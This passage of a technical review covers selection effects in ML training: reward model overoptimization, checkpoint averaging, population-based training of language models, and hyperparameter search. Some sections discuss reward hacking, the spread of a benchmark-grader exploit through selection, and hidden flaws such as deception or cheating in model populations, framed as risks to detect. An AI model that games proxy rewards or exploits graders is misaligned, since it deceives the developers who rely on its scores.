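Stricter acceptance rules should prevent some of these false gains, but none of those tested beat the greedy rule over whole runs. One rule used estimates from earlier experiments to set a threshold that each gain had to pass. With 16 questions, it ended an average of 2.1 points below the greedy rule, with an uncertainty of about 1.1 points. Another rule chose a winner on half the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below the greedy rule. Requiring a statistically significant improvement did much worse on sorting questions, ending 7.4 and 12.3 points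 below the greedy rule for the two models. With so few questions, a rule strict enough to block most false improvements also blocks many real ones. The greedy rule may also already be stricter in practice because of lock-in, in which a current version with a lucky score is hard to beat.

A strict rule can do better when developers have more data and judge a single update. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) studied updates to conventional classifiers, such as decision trees, on five collections of datasets. Under a rule that accepted any positive validation gain, 12.5 to 25.6 percent of accepted updates brought no improvement on new data. For gains of half a point or less, the figure was 38 to 64 percent. *BRIDGE* divides 1,800 examples into three parts, tests each chosen update on a part not used to choose it, and accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. This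 cut the share of false improvements to at most 1.7 percent.

The two studies measured different things. Sunaryono counted how many accepted updates were false, and a rule can do well on that count by rejecting almost everything. Hu and Tang measured the quality of the final system, which also suffers when a rule rejects real improvements.

When hundreds of questions are used to pick one checkpoint from a finished fine-tuning run, Chang's difference of about 1.3 points between the selection questions and new ones is a closer guide to the expected inflation than Hu and Tang's 13 to 20 points. Hu and Tang's figures don't estimate the inflation from choosing checkpoints, because rewriting an instruction often changes accuracy by many points and their systems reused a very small set for many rounds.

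### When a reward model chooses the checkpoint

In reinforcement learning from human preferences, choosing the checkpoint that the reward model scores highest can fail even with enough prompts to make sampling noise negligible. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the reward model's score kept rising after the "gold" score, which stood in for people's judgments, had started to fall. Choosing by the reward model's score would therefore tend to pick a checkpoint from after the gold score had peaked.

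"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fitted a formula to the gold score during reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, the gain in gold score is d(α − β log d), where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and falls to zero at log d = α/β, where d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Since d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, the formula implies that training for about 2.7 times the ideal number of steps would leave the model no better than when it started, if the trend held that far.

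The winner's curse can't fully explain this decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the only error were independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would always predict a higher gold score. The proxy must therefore have other errors, such as rewarding some feature past the point where people like it. To find that point, developers need a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings, at several checkpoints. Shrinking the winner's score to correct for noise wouldn't reveal it.

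A common safeguard penalizes the model during training for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early did. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Over-optimization also occurs when models are trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted the rate at which GPT-4 preferred these models' answers to reference answers. Discouraging long answers changed the balance between divergence and quality but did not prevent over-optimization.

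More preference data raises the achievable gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-weight reward model. In their theory, the gain grows roughly as the square root of either the log of the number of comparisons, M, or the allowed divergence, K, whichever is smaller. If divergence isn't the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 25 percent.

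The theory also suggests stopping once the divergence reaches about the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a typical prompt. Going further risks exploiting the proxy's errors. But Aouad and colleagues tested methods that choose or reweight a model's answers. Reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same gain, so developers can't apply this limit directly to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run.

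### Averaging checkpoints instead of choosing one

Developers can avoid picking a single checkpoint by averaging each weight across several. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) compares this with averaging the checkpoints' predictions, which avoids any damage from mixing weights but requires running every checkpoint.

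Averaging can help because training steps are noisy. Suppose each late checkpoint deviates randomly from the same good solution, and the loss rises with the square of the deviation. If the deviations are independent, averaging six checkpoints removes five-sixths of the extra loss. If they correlate at 0.5, it removes about 42 percent, and at 0.9 only about 8 percent. This fits earlier findings, summarized in *Trajectory Soup* (2026), that averaging helped more when the learning rate was high and the checkpoints were far enough apart.

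Averaging models from separate runs is riskier than averaging checkpoints from one run, because runs with different seeds can end in different basins and the average may then fall in the high-loss region between them. Teams usually reduce this risk by starting the runs from the same pretrained weights. *Trajectory Soup* trains several such branches, averages selected checkpoints within each, and then combines the branch averages.

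Averaging checkpoints also avoids the winner's curse if developers decide in advance which ones to include, but not if they try many combinations and keep the best. Averaging can't remove a flaw that all the checkpoints share, so a model averaged from the end of a run may still have misalignment that an earlier checkpoint didn't have.

Averaging checkpoints has had mixed results in large pretraining runs. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), averaging the last six pretraining checkpoints, with more weight on later ones, consistently produced a stronger model than any of the six. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), several averages brought small gains in German but none in English. The best simple average scored 77.28 percent on the English tests, compared with 77.39 percent for the best single checkpoint, and the developers kept the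 single checkpoint. The 0.11-point difference is too small to show that either model is better in English, especially since the developers had compared several of each kind.

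## Experiments with population-based training

Population-based training makes selection part of the run, so each winner becomes the starting point for more gradient descent.

### The algorithm

Jaderberg and colleagues describe the method as a loop that runs on every model in the population (its "members") in parallel:

1. Each member starts with its own random weights and its own hyperparameters, drawn at random from ranges that the researchers choose.
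2. Each member trains by gradient descent for a while.
3. The program scores each member on the measure the researchers care about, such as validation accuracy.
4. If a member scores poorly, the program replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a stronger member.
5. The program alters the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.
6. Training continues from the copied weights, and the loop repeats. At the end, the researchers keep the highest scorer.

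The researchers tried several rules for step 4. Under one, any member in the bottom 20 percent copies a random member of the top 20 percent. Under another, a member is compared with a second, randomly chosen member and copies it only if the second member's recent scores are significantly better, which gives some protection against noise. Members only need to read one another's scores and weights from shared storage, so a population of 40 takes about as long as a single run but uses 40 times the hardware.

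Suppose four models start with different learning rates. Every 1,000 steps, the program replaces the lowest-scoring model with a copy of the highest-scoring one and multiplies the copy's learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2.

| Model | Learning rate to step 1,000 | Score | Learning rate to step 2,000 | Score | Learning rate after step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0008 | 31 | 0.00032 (copy of B) | 57 | 0.00032 |
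| B | 0.0004 | 46 | 0.0004 | 54 | 0.0004 |
| C | 0.0002 | 43 | 0.0002 | 52 | 0.0002 |
| D | 0.0001 | 38 | 0.0001 | 47 | 0.000256 (copy of A) |

If D wins in the end, its weights will have trained at a learning rate of 0.0004 for 1,000 steps (as B), at 0.00032 for another 1,000 (as A), and at 0.000256 after that. Nobody planned this schedule, and a search over fixed learning rates could not have found it. In one of Jaderberg's experiments, on translation, the learning rate started small, jumped by a factor of about a thousand and then decayed, much like the schedule that experts had tuned by hand.

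D also inherits everything else that B and then A had learned, including habits that nobody scored. Right after the copy, D and A behave identically, and only later training can make them differ. Some versions of the method also copy the optimizer state, the running averages of recent gradients that many training methods use to set the size of each step.

### Results in games, translation and images

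Jaderberg's team gave each baseline the same number of members and training steps as the population. For games, the baseline was random search over hyperparameters. For translation and image generation, it was a schedule that researchers had already tuned heavily.

| Task | Members | Baseline | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 levels of a 3D maze environment (% of human score) | 40 | 93 | 106 |
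| 4 Atari games (% of human score) | 80 | 147 | 181 |
| 6 StarCraft II mini-games (% of human score) | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| English-to-German translation (BLEU, overlap with human translations) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Generating small pictures (Inception score, a measure of image quality) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The translation gain was 0.52 points on the validation set used for selection and 0.35 on the test set. The winner's curse would produce such a gap, but the two sets may also differ in difficulty. In the image experiments, the researchers used one classifier to select models and another to compute the reported score, so that selection couldn't directly optimize that score.

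Copying weights and altering hyperparameters worked best together. On four maze levels with 20 members, copying weights alone beat random search on two levels and lost on two. Adapting hyperparameters without copying weights did worse than random search on three. The full method beat random search on all four, but it needed a reasonably large population. With ten members, it did worse than random search on two of the four Atari games.

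*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) credits the method with two well-known successes from 2019: human-level play in the video game Quake III's Capture the Flag mode, and grandmaster-level StarCraft II play by DeepMind's AlphaStar. The paper also notes that developers have rarely used the method on language models.

### Greedy selection

Population-based training can remove a member that scores poorly early on but would have done best in the end. The learning rate is the standard example. Lowering it usually raises the score at once, because the weights fluctuate less and settle into the nearest good solution. But good schedules often keep it high for much of training so that the model can find a better solution first. A population that copies whichever member currently scores highest will lower its learning rate too soon.

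*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) tested population-based training on ImageNet with 50 members, tuning only the learning rate. New networks trained with the resulting schedules averaged 71.7 percent test accuracy, compared with 76.6 percent for a hand-tuned schedule.

FIRE PBT, a remedy for the greediness of ordinary PBT, splits the population into groups. One group runs the ordinary greedy method. A second "parent" group is scored on how quickly its weights improve when trained with the greedy group's hyperparameters. To measure this, a separate worker called an evaluator copies the weights of a parent member and the hyperparameters of the best greedy member, then trains. The program compares the evaluators' learning curves from points of equal accuracy and gives the parent with the steeper curve a higher rating. If an evaluator improves significantly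 faster than the greedy member whose hyperparameters it copied, that member copies the evaluator's weights. More groups can be added behind the parent group in the same way.

A network with a high learning rate can survive in a parent group even when its current accuracy is mediocre. The method assumes that, of two networks with similar accuracy and hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better. On ImageNet, it reached 76.5 percent accuracy, which matched the hand-tuned schedule. Each experiment with 50 workers used about 50 times the computation of one training run.

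The waiting time between selections also controls how greedily the method favors short-term gains. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) trained 32 simulated robots at a time on five movement tasks, with a selection every million steps. On a walking task, ordinary population-based training scored 3,822 after 50 million steps, ahead of random search at 3,309. After a billion steps it had reached only 3,870, compared with 7,005 for random search. By then, ordinary population-based training trailed random search on four of the five tasks.

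Training four groups of eight members, with selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively, gave better results. If a member of a slower group outscores one in a faster group, the faster group can copy both its weights and its hyperparameters. A slower group can copy only weights from a faster one, so a learning rate that fell too early can't spread to the slower groups. This version scored 9,545 on the walking task and beat random search on all five tasks.

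### Predicting good hyperparameters

Bayesian variants replace the random changes in step 5 with predictions. The simplest, PB2, records how much each member's score changed under its hyperparameters at each stage of training. It fits a statistical model to these records and picks new hyperparameters whose predicted improvement is large or very uncertain. Later variants handle choices between categories, such as which of two loss functions to use, and can change the network's design.

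Better predictions of the next improvement can make population-based training greedier. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) compared five variants and found that the Bayesian ones tended to be greedier. Greediness helped on tasks where short-term gains lead to long-term ones and hurt on others, so no variant was best overall. The paper also found that the mathematical guarantees for the Bayesian variants were weaker than earlier papers had claimed. Given enough time, these variants approach the results of the greedy schedule, which may not be the best one. In Doulazmi's experiments, PB2 also fell behind random search in the long run.

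In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025), the same three researchers then tried to remove the need to choose a waiting time between selections. Their method first selects members after every 1 percent of the training budget. When progress stalls, it restarts with twice the waiting time. At each restart, it gives half the members new random weights, and for the other half it shrinks the existing weights and adds noise.

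With populations of eight on eight tasks, the new method clearly beat five older variants with untuned waiting times. With the best of four waiting times for each task, one Bayesian variant scored slightly higher than the new method, but the difference wasn't significant and the tuning took four times the computation. The tuned score is also probably a little inflated, because it uses the best of four results.

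### Population-Based Post-Training

Xu's team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, applied the idea to reinforcement learning on language models. Their main experiments used eight copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They trained the copies with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones. The tasks were logic puzzles (Enigmata), a mix of mathematics, science, programming and instruction following (Nemotron), and everyday jobs done by writing code to operate simulated apps (AppWorld). A fourth experiment, on a simulated personal assistant, used a model with 9 billion weights.

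Each member of the population trained on four GPUs for 66 hours, for a total of 2,112 GPU-hours. The baseline was eight independent runs with the same resources. Both the population and the baseline started from hyperparameters that the researchers had tuned by hand in earlier trial runs, and the total excludes the compute used for that tuning.

Some hyperparameters, such as the number of attempts the model makes at each problem, make training much slower. Comparing members' latest checkpoints would favor those that had used more computation. Xu and colleagues instead compare each member with the most recent results the others had reached within the same running time.

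The rule for what happens next depends on how far a member is behind. A member outside the bottom quarter carries on unchanged. For a member in the bottom quarter:

- If it trails the best member by more than 5 percent of the best score, and by more than the standard deviation of the members' scores, it copies the weights and optimizer state of a strong member. It takes each hyperparameter at random from its own settings or the donor's, and the program then alters some of them.
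- If it trails by less than that but by more than 2 percent of the best score, and by more than a tenth of the standard deviation, it keeps its weights and the program alters only its hyperparameters.
- If the gap is smaller still, it carries on.

When the best score is 80 percent, the minimum gaps are 4 points for copying and 1.6 points for altering. The donor can be any of the top three members or one of up to ten earlier checkpoints that scored at least as well as the current best. In the main experiments, each hyperparameter had a 20 percent chance of changing, usually by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. After a change, a member could not change again for at least 40 minutes. Forty minutes is only about 1 percent of the training time, but the population kept its lead until the end, so greediness doesn't seem to have done much harm over 66 hours.

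Gains were largest when the researchers deliberately started the puzzle training from poor hyperparameters, including a learning rate twice the tuned value. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over the last fifth of training. "Best" means the member with the highest validation score.

| Method | Tuned start, average | Tuned start, best | Poor start, average | Poor start, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
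| 8 independent runs | 75.4 | 78.0 | 40.9 | 45.9 |
| Copying alone | 77.7 | 77.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Copying and altered hyperparameters | 77.6 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

Altering hyperparameters let the population escape the poor start by lowering its median learning rate to about a quarter of the initial value. Copying alone couldn't change the learning rate, but it prevented most of the collapse by repeatedly replacing models that had deteriorated.

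The 40.9 percent figure makes the independent runs look worse than they would be in practice. They improved at first and then got much worse, and the table covers only the end of training. A developer who saved checkpoints and kept a good early one would have avoided much of the decline. Ordinary checkpoint selection could therefore provide part of copying's 29-point advantage with almost no extra compute.

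Good final hyperparameters don't account for the whole gain either. On Nemotron, Xu's team combined the population's final hyperparameters into one fixed set and used it to train eight new models from the start. These models beat the original independent runs but not the population. Jaderberg's team had found the same in the maze environment, where training with the final hyperparameters throughout did worse than following the full schedule.

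### The best member against the best independent run

A developer who pays for eight runs normally releases the best one, so the population's average is less relevant than its best member. With a tuned start on the puzzles, the best independent run scored 78.0 percent and the best member of the population scored 78.1 percent. A score from one pass through the 998 test questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so these results are indistinguishable.

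The next table extends the comparison to the other tasks with published figures. It also includes eight independent runs that started with the same varied hyperparameters as the population but kept them fixed and never copied one another. Each figure is the test score of the member with the best validation score, except in the two columns of averages.

| Test | Independent, average | Independent, best | Independent with varied settings, best | Population, average | Population, best |
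|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron | 49.3 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 78.5 | 72.8 | 84.7 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 68.4 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 |

The population's average is 2 to 11 points higher on every test. Its best member scores well above the best independent run on AppWorld's normal tasks, but below it on the challenge tasks. On Nemotron, its lead over the independent runs is much smaller when those runs start with varied hyperparameters instead of identical ones. When Xu's team repeated the whole Nemotron population with a new seed, its best member scored 60.1, almost the same as the 60.0 from the independent runs with varied hyperparameters.

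Members of one population influence each other, so a population of eight counts as one result, not eight. The average fell only from 60.6 to 59.8 in the Nemotron repeat, which is reassuring. But small differences between best members could easily reverse in another run.

Population-based training makes the final choice less important. With the 9-billion-weight model on Nemotron, the members with the best and worst validation scores got 64.1 and 64.0 percent on the test, while the corresponding independent runs got 59.4 and 48.6 percent. This consistency may be more useful than a slightly better top candidate for a team that can't measure its final candidates well.

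### Noisy scores and changing test conditions

The puzzle validation set had only 229 questions, and each member answered every question twice. At 78 percent accuracy, the standard error of a score is about 1.9 points if the two answers are independent, and 2.7 if they are always both right or both wrong. If half of the error variance is common to all members, as in the earlier example with 16 candidates, the standard error specific to each member is about 1.4 to 1.9 points.

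Among eight equally good members, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would then average 3.9 to 5.5 points. Copying requires a gap of about 4 points, so noise alone could often trigger it. Closely related members may share more than half of the error, which would make such copying rarer. Replacing a model with an equally good one doesn't directly reduce the population's skill, but it does reduce its variety.

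The program could also change how it tested a member. The hyperparameters it could alter included the sampling temperature during evaluation and, on AppWorld, the maximum length of each response. A member could therefore score higher and become a donor without any improvement in its weights. The independent runs kept their original test conditions, although both methods had the same total token budget per task.

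Xu's team checked this by repeating two experiments with fixed test conditions. The population's average fell from 60.6 to 58.6 percent on Nemotron, from 84.7 to 82.8 on AppWorld's normal tasks, and from 63.2 to 60.3 on the challenge tasks. All three remained above the averages for independent runs, so test conditions explain at most a minority of the gains. They can't explain the higher average on the puzzles with a tuned start, because copying alone produced it while every setting stayed fixed.

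The highest test score on the puzzles was 81.0 percent with a population of 16, compared with 79.4 percent with a population of 8, for twice the computation. The winner's curse probably accounts for some of this 1.6-point increase, because each figure is the highest single result that any member got at any time, chosen on the test set itself, and the larger population had more results to choose from. In the population of eight, the highest result was 1.2 points above the average of the member chosen by validation.

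### Descent from a single ancestor

When one member copies another, the population can lose one of its original lines of descent, and it gains a new one only if someone adds fresh random weights. In the small example, A, B and D all descend from B after only two rounds. Jaderberg's team drew family trees for a population of Atari agents and a population of image generators. In each, every final member descended from a single initial member, though several large families had survived for a long time before that.

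Even if the scores are pure noise, all members of a population eventually descend from one. If a random member of a population of eight copies another random member each time, this takes (8 − 1)², or 49, copies on average. Xu's puzzle population made 82 copies in its full run. Favoring strong donors speeds up the loss of lines, and using earlier checkpoints as donors can slow it down, so 49 is only a rough estimate here. Still, all eight final members probably descended from one of the original eight. Those eight had started from the same pretrained model, so the variety the population lost had built up during post-training.

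Lost variety can reduce performance, because once all the members are near copies of one mediocre solution, there is no better one to copy. Doulazmi and colleagues ran populations in which members copied only weights and all kept the same default hyperparameters. On some tasks, copying helped by spreading the progress of members that had been lucky in exploring. On others, the population did worse than 32 independent runs. Premature cuts in the learning rate can't have been the cause, since the hyperparameters never changed.

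Common descent also affects traits unrelated to the score. Suppose one of eight initial members develops a hidden flaw that doesn't affect its score, and later training doesn't change the flaw. If all the final members descend from one initial member, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all of them have the flaw and a 7 in 8 chance that none does. With eight independent runs, the chance of releasing the flawed model is also 1 in 8, but a developer may notice the flaw because that model behaves differently from the other seven, and can switch to one of them. When the members of a population are closely related, their agreement is weak evidence that a behavior is normal for the training recipe.

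If exploiting a flaw in a benchmark raises the score, selection will spread the exploit. Xu's team found and fixed several flaws in the puzzle benchmark before their experiments. In one number puzzle, for example, the grading program had accepted arithmetic operators that the rules didn't allow. The same program scored the validation set, so if the flaw had remained, copying could have passed the exploit to members of the population that hadn't discovered it.

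### Safety traits in populations

Xu's team reports task scores, which don't measure whether copying changed how often the models refused harmful requests, deceived users or cheated. The closest evidence comes from much smaller models. In *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023) trained populations of 32 image classifiers and measured ordinary accuracy and adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on images altered slightly to fool the classifier. Selecting for accuracy alone produced classifiers with poor robustness. In similar experiments on fairness, selecting only for equal treatment of men and women produced mostly inaccurate models.

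These objectives were already known to conflict, so the result doesn't mean that selecting for skill always damages safety. But it points to a risk in letting a population adjust its own training. In the fairness experiments, the hyperparameters that the program could adjust included the weight of a penalty for unequal treatment, which it could set to zero. If the penalty reduces accuracy and selection is based only on accuracy, members with a weaker penalty will be favored. A language model developer could face the same problem by letting a population adjust a penalty meant to keep a model close to its original behavior.

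Dushatskiy and colleagues addressed the conflict by changing how the program ranks members. One member outranks another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. When neither outranks the other, the program favors members whose combination of scores is unlike those already ranked, which preserves a range of compromises. In every task they tried, this gave better sets of compromises than selecting on one measure or on a weighted combination. However, the method requires a usable score for each trait, so it can't protect unmeasured traits.

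Xu's method records every checkpoint it evaluates, along with the checkpoint's score and settings. Researchers with such records could test a final model's ancestors for refusals or cheating, find when a behavior first appeared, and see whether it spread through copying or several members learned it separately.

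## Experiments with hyperparameter search

In a hyperparameter search, researchers train models with different settings, such as learning rates, and keep the settings that produce the best scores. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values. Unlike population-based training, the methods in this section don't copy weights from one run to another.

### How search methods work

Random search draws configurations at random from ranges that researchers choose, trains a model with each, and keeps the best. The runs can all go in parallel, but bad configurations take as much computation as good ones.

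Bayesian optimization uses earlier results to decide which configuration to try next, as PB2 does within a population. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, tries a configuration whose predicted score is very good or very uncertain, and refits the model with the new result. This usually takes fewer runs, but each choice has to wait for earlier results.

Successive halving saves computation by stopping weak runs early. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a series of rounds, or "rungs". The program trains every configuration briefly, keeps the best 1/η of them, multiplies the training budget for each one left by η, and repeats. With η = 3, nine configurations might train for 1 unit each, the best three for 3 units each, and the best one for 9.

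Researchers have to decide how long the first rung lasts. *Hyperband* (2016) runs halving several times with different lengths. For a maximum budget of 81 units and η = 3, the rule in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives five runs, which start with 81 configurations for 1 unit each, 34 for 3 units, 15 for 9, 8 for 27, and 5 for the full 81. The last run is ordinary random search. According to *DEHB* (2021), Hyperband is therefore at most a constant factor slower than random search, but it can fall behind Bayesian optimization in long searches because it doesn't learn from earlier configurations.

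Ordinary halving has to wait for the slowest run in each rung. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains how an asynchronous version, ASHA, avoids the wait by promoting a configuration as soon as it ranks high enough among those that have finished the rung so far. Li and colleagues estimate that ASHA wrongly promotes about √n of the n configurations in the first rung, which is 10% of 100 configurations but only 1% of 10,000.

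### A slow starter among 16 configurations

Suppose a team has 16 configurations, and a full run takes 16,000 steps. Halving removes the worse half after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps. If surviving runs continue from their checkpoints, the search takes 48,000 steps, compared with 256,000 for training all 16 to the end. The table shows the validation loss of three configurations, including the loss C would have reached if its run had continued.

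| Configuration | 1,000 steps | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (low learning rate) | 3.60 | 3.40 | 3.25 | 3.15 | 3.10 |
| B (medium) | 3.65 | 3.42 | 3.24 | 3.12 | 3.05 |
| C (high) | 4.00 | 3.65 | 3.35 | 3.10 | 2.95 |

If eight configurations have a loss of 3.85 or less after 1,000 steps, C is eliminated in the first round. A and B are the last two, and B wins with a final loss of 3.05, although C would have reached a lower loss of 2.95 if its training had continued.

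C really was worse after 1,000 steps, so a larger validation set wouldn't have kept it from being eliminated. The team could have found it by training all 16 configurations for 8,000 steps and continuing only with the best one, but that takes 136,000 steps, nearly three times as many. Training five randomly chosen configurations to the end would have had only a 31 percent chance of including C.

### Early stopping favors fast early progress

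Early stopping has the same weakness as greedy population-based training, which lowers the learning rate too soon. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) traced the problem to the shape of the loss. They studied an artificial 1,000-dimensional loss that was steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, with noisy gradients. A lower learning rate quickly reduces the loss caused by noise in the steep directions but almost stops progress in the flat ones.

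A greedy learning-rate schedule, which minimized the loss at each next step, ended with a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps. A schedule chosen to minimize the final loss kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it, and ended at 4.25. The bias toward short-term gains requires both noise and a loss that is steeper in some directions than in others. Without noise, the greedy schedule did as well as the other.

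The same thing happened with a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. When the researchers chose the schedule by the loss after 100 steps, the training loss after 20,000 steps was over a thousand times higher than when they chose it by the final loss. The classification errors differed much less. The researchers tuned schedules by gradient descent rather than halving, but both methods can go wrong when researchers use a short run to judge a long one.

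Newer experiments show that rankings also change during language model training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. The loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell toward the end of training. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that, on a model with 124 million weights, had a higher loss than another method early on but a lower one near the end. It had kept the effective learning rate higher, which sped up learning but added noise that hid the benefit until the final learning rate decay.

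Warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its peak, causes a similar problem. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained language models with 60 million to 350 million weights for up to 128,000 steps. At high peak learning rates, a longer warmup often gave a worse loss early and a better one later. The best runs warmed up for 30,000 to 50,000 steps, so a first cut at 10,000 steps would have come before they reached their peak learning rate.

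But a bad choice had a fairly small effect on the loss. Using a warmup of about 1,000 steps raised the loss by an average of 0.014 over the best warmup tested. Topollai and Choromanska did better by fitting a curve to losses from the first 32,000 steps and using it to predict which warmup would be best later. Their choices raised the loss by only 0.0016. This approach uses early results to forecast the final ranking, whereas halving relies on the ranking not changing much.

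On smaller systems, that assumption often works well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) tested 200 random configurations on each of 17 datasets. It trained each configuration for one epoch (one pass through the training data), then trained the best three for 100 epochs. This took about 500 epochs per dataset instead of 20,000 and usually lost little accuracy, though the loss was statistically significant on some datasets. Halving and methods that extrapolate learning curves offered little or no improvement over stopping every run after the same number of epochs.

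Egele and colleagues used only simple, fully connected networks, and their configurations varied enormously. On some datasets, most configurations did worse than always giving the same answer, and a short run is enough to identify those. Language model developers often choose among configurations that are all reasonable, and early differences between these are less informative. A language model's whole pretraining run can also be a single epoch.

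### Small validation sets favor lucky configurations

Even if every run finishes, a long search can end with a worse configuration than one it had selected earlier. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer call this overtuning in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). The current winner is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the current winner's test error minus the lowest test error of any winner up to that point.

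For example, suppose the first configuration has a test error of 20 percent, a later winner has 16 percent, and the final winner has 17 percent. Overtuning is 1 percentage point. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement any winner made over the first configuration, here 4 points, which gives 0.25. If the final winner had a test error of 21 percent, relative overtuning would be 1.25, and the search would have ended with a worse configuration than it started with.

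Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed seven large collections of search results, mostly from small models trained on tables of data. About 60 percent of searches had no overtuning, and 70 percent had relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10 percent had relative overtuning above 1, which the researchers call severe. Rates varied widely between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while two had some overtuning in more than half of their searches and severe overtuning in more than 15 percent.

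These rates exclude the 38.5 percent of searches in which no winner improved the test score by at least 0.001 over the first configuration. Some of the excluded searches must have replaced the first configuration with a worse one, so the rate of severe failures may be higher than 10 percent.

In a separate analysis of 14,400 searches, each with 500 configurations, having 5,000 examples instead of 500 reduced the odds of overtuning by about 47 percent. Repeated cross-validation reduced them by about 38 percent compared with a single validation set. Overtuning was slightly more likely with Bayesian optimization than with random search, but about a quarter smaller when it occurred. Stopping the search early helped only a little, perhaps because it also misses configurations that really are better.

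These percentages don't apply directly to language models, whose validation sets can be much larger or, for resource-intensive tasks, much smaller. But Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 selection questions showed that the same mechanism affects language models.

### Fixed compute budgets favor cheap settings

When every candidate gets the same amount of computation, a small model can process more data than a large one. This happened in *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026), which trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to play a video game. It compared four model sizes at each of three compute budgets, and the smallest model performed best at every budget.

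The result depended on the compute budgets. According to the curve the researchers fitted to these runs, the best model size grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.63. The best size at the largest of the three budgets was 4.2 million weights, so 75 million would be best only at about 100 times that budget. The researchers had much larger budgets for their final runs and chose models with 10 million and 75 million weights. The larger model reached a lower loss (0.765 compared with 0.797) but used more compute.

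Any setting that slows training is at a disadvantage when researchers compare runs after equal time. ASHA may further favor fast configurations, because the first to finish a rung are compared with only the few others that have also finished it.

The best optimizer for language models also depended on the amount of training data relative to model size. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, Muon performed best when this ratio was low, but Kron and Soap outperformed it with eight times the standard amount of data.

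### Tuning on small models

Large pretraining runs are too expensive to repeat many times, so developers tune hyperparameters on small models and use them on a large one. The best-known method, maximal update parametrization (μP), adjusts the initial weights and learning rates of different layers as the model gets wider, so that the best base learning rate stays about the same. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) recounts the original demonstration on language models, in which researchers tuned a model with 40 million weights and successfully used the settings on one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model. The method doesn't guarantee good results when the batch size, training length or architecture changes.

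Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, tested μP in about 1,000 pretraining runs on Arabic and English text. They chose a learning rate and weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training) on a model with 150 million weights. These settings still worked well at 380 million and 600 million weights, but at 1.43 billion the best base learning rate was 0.003, not the 0.01 chosen on the small model.

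For models trained on both languages, tuning each size separately improved the validation loss by less than 1 percent, but at 1.43 billion weights it raised accuracy on science questions by 3.7 points in Arabic and 4.9 in English. For models trained only on Arabic, tuning lowered the loss by 3.1 percent at that size but raised accuracy by only about 1 point, to 32.3 percent, where random guessing would score 25 percent. So transferred hyperparameters may nearly match the loss of tuned ones and still give lower benchmark accuracy, and tuning that lowers the loss may not visibly improve skill.

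Developers can also tune several small models and extrapolate the trend. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) fitted a formula for the learning rate to models with 550 million to 3 billion weights, then compared it with a version of μP that used a 2-billion-weight model. Models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens, both scored better on benchmarks throughout training with the formula's learning rate.

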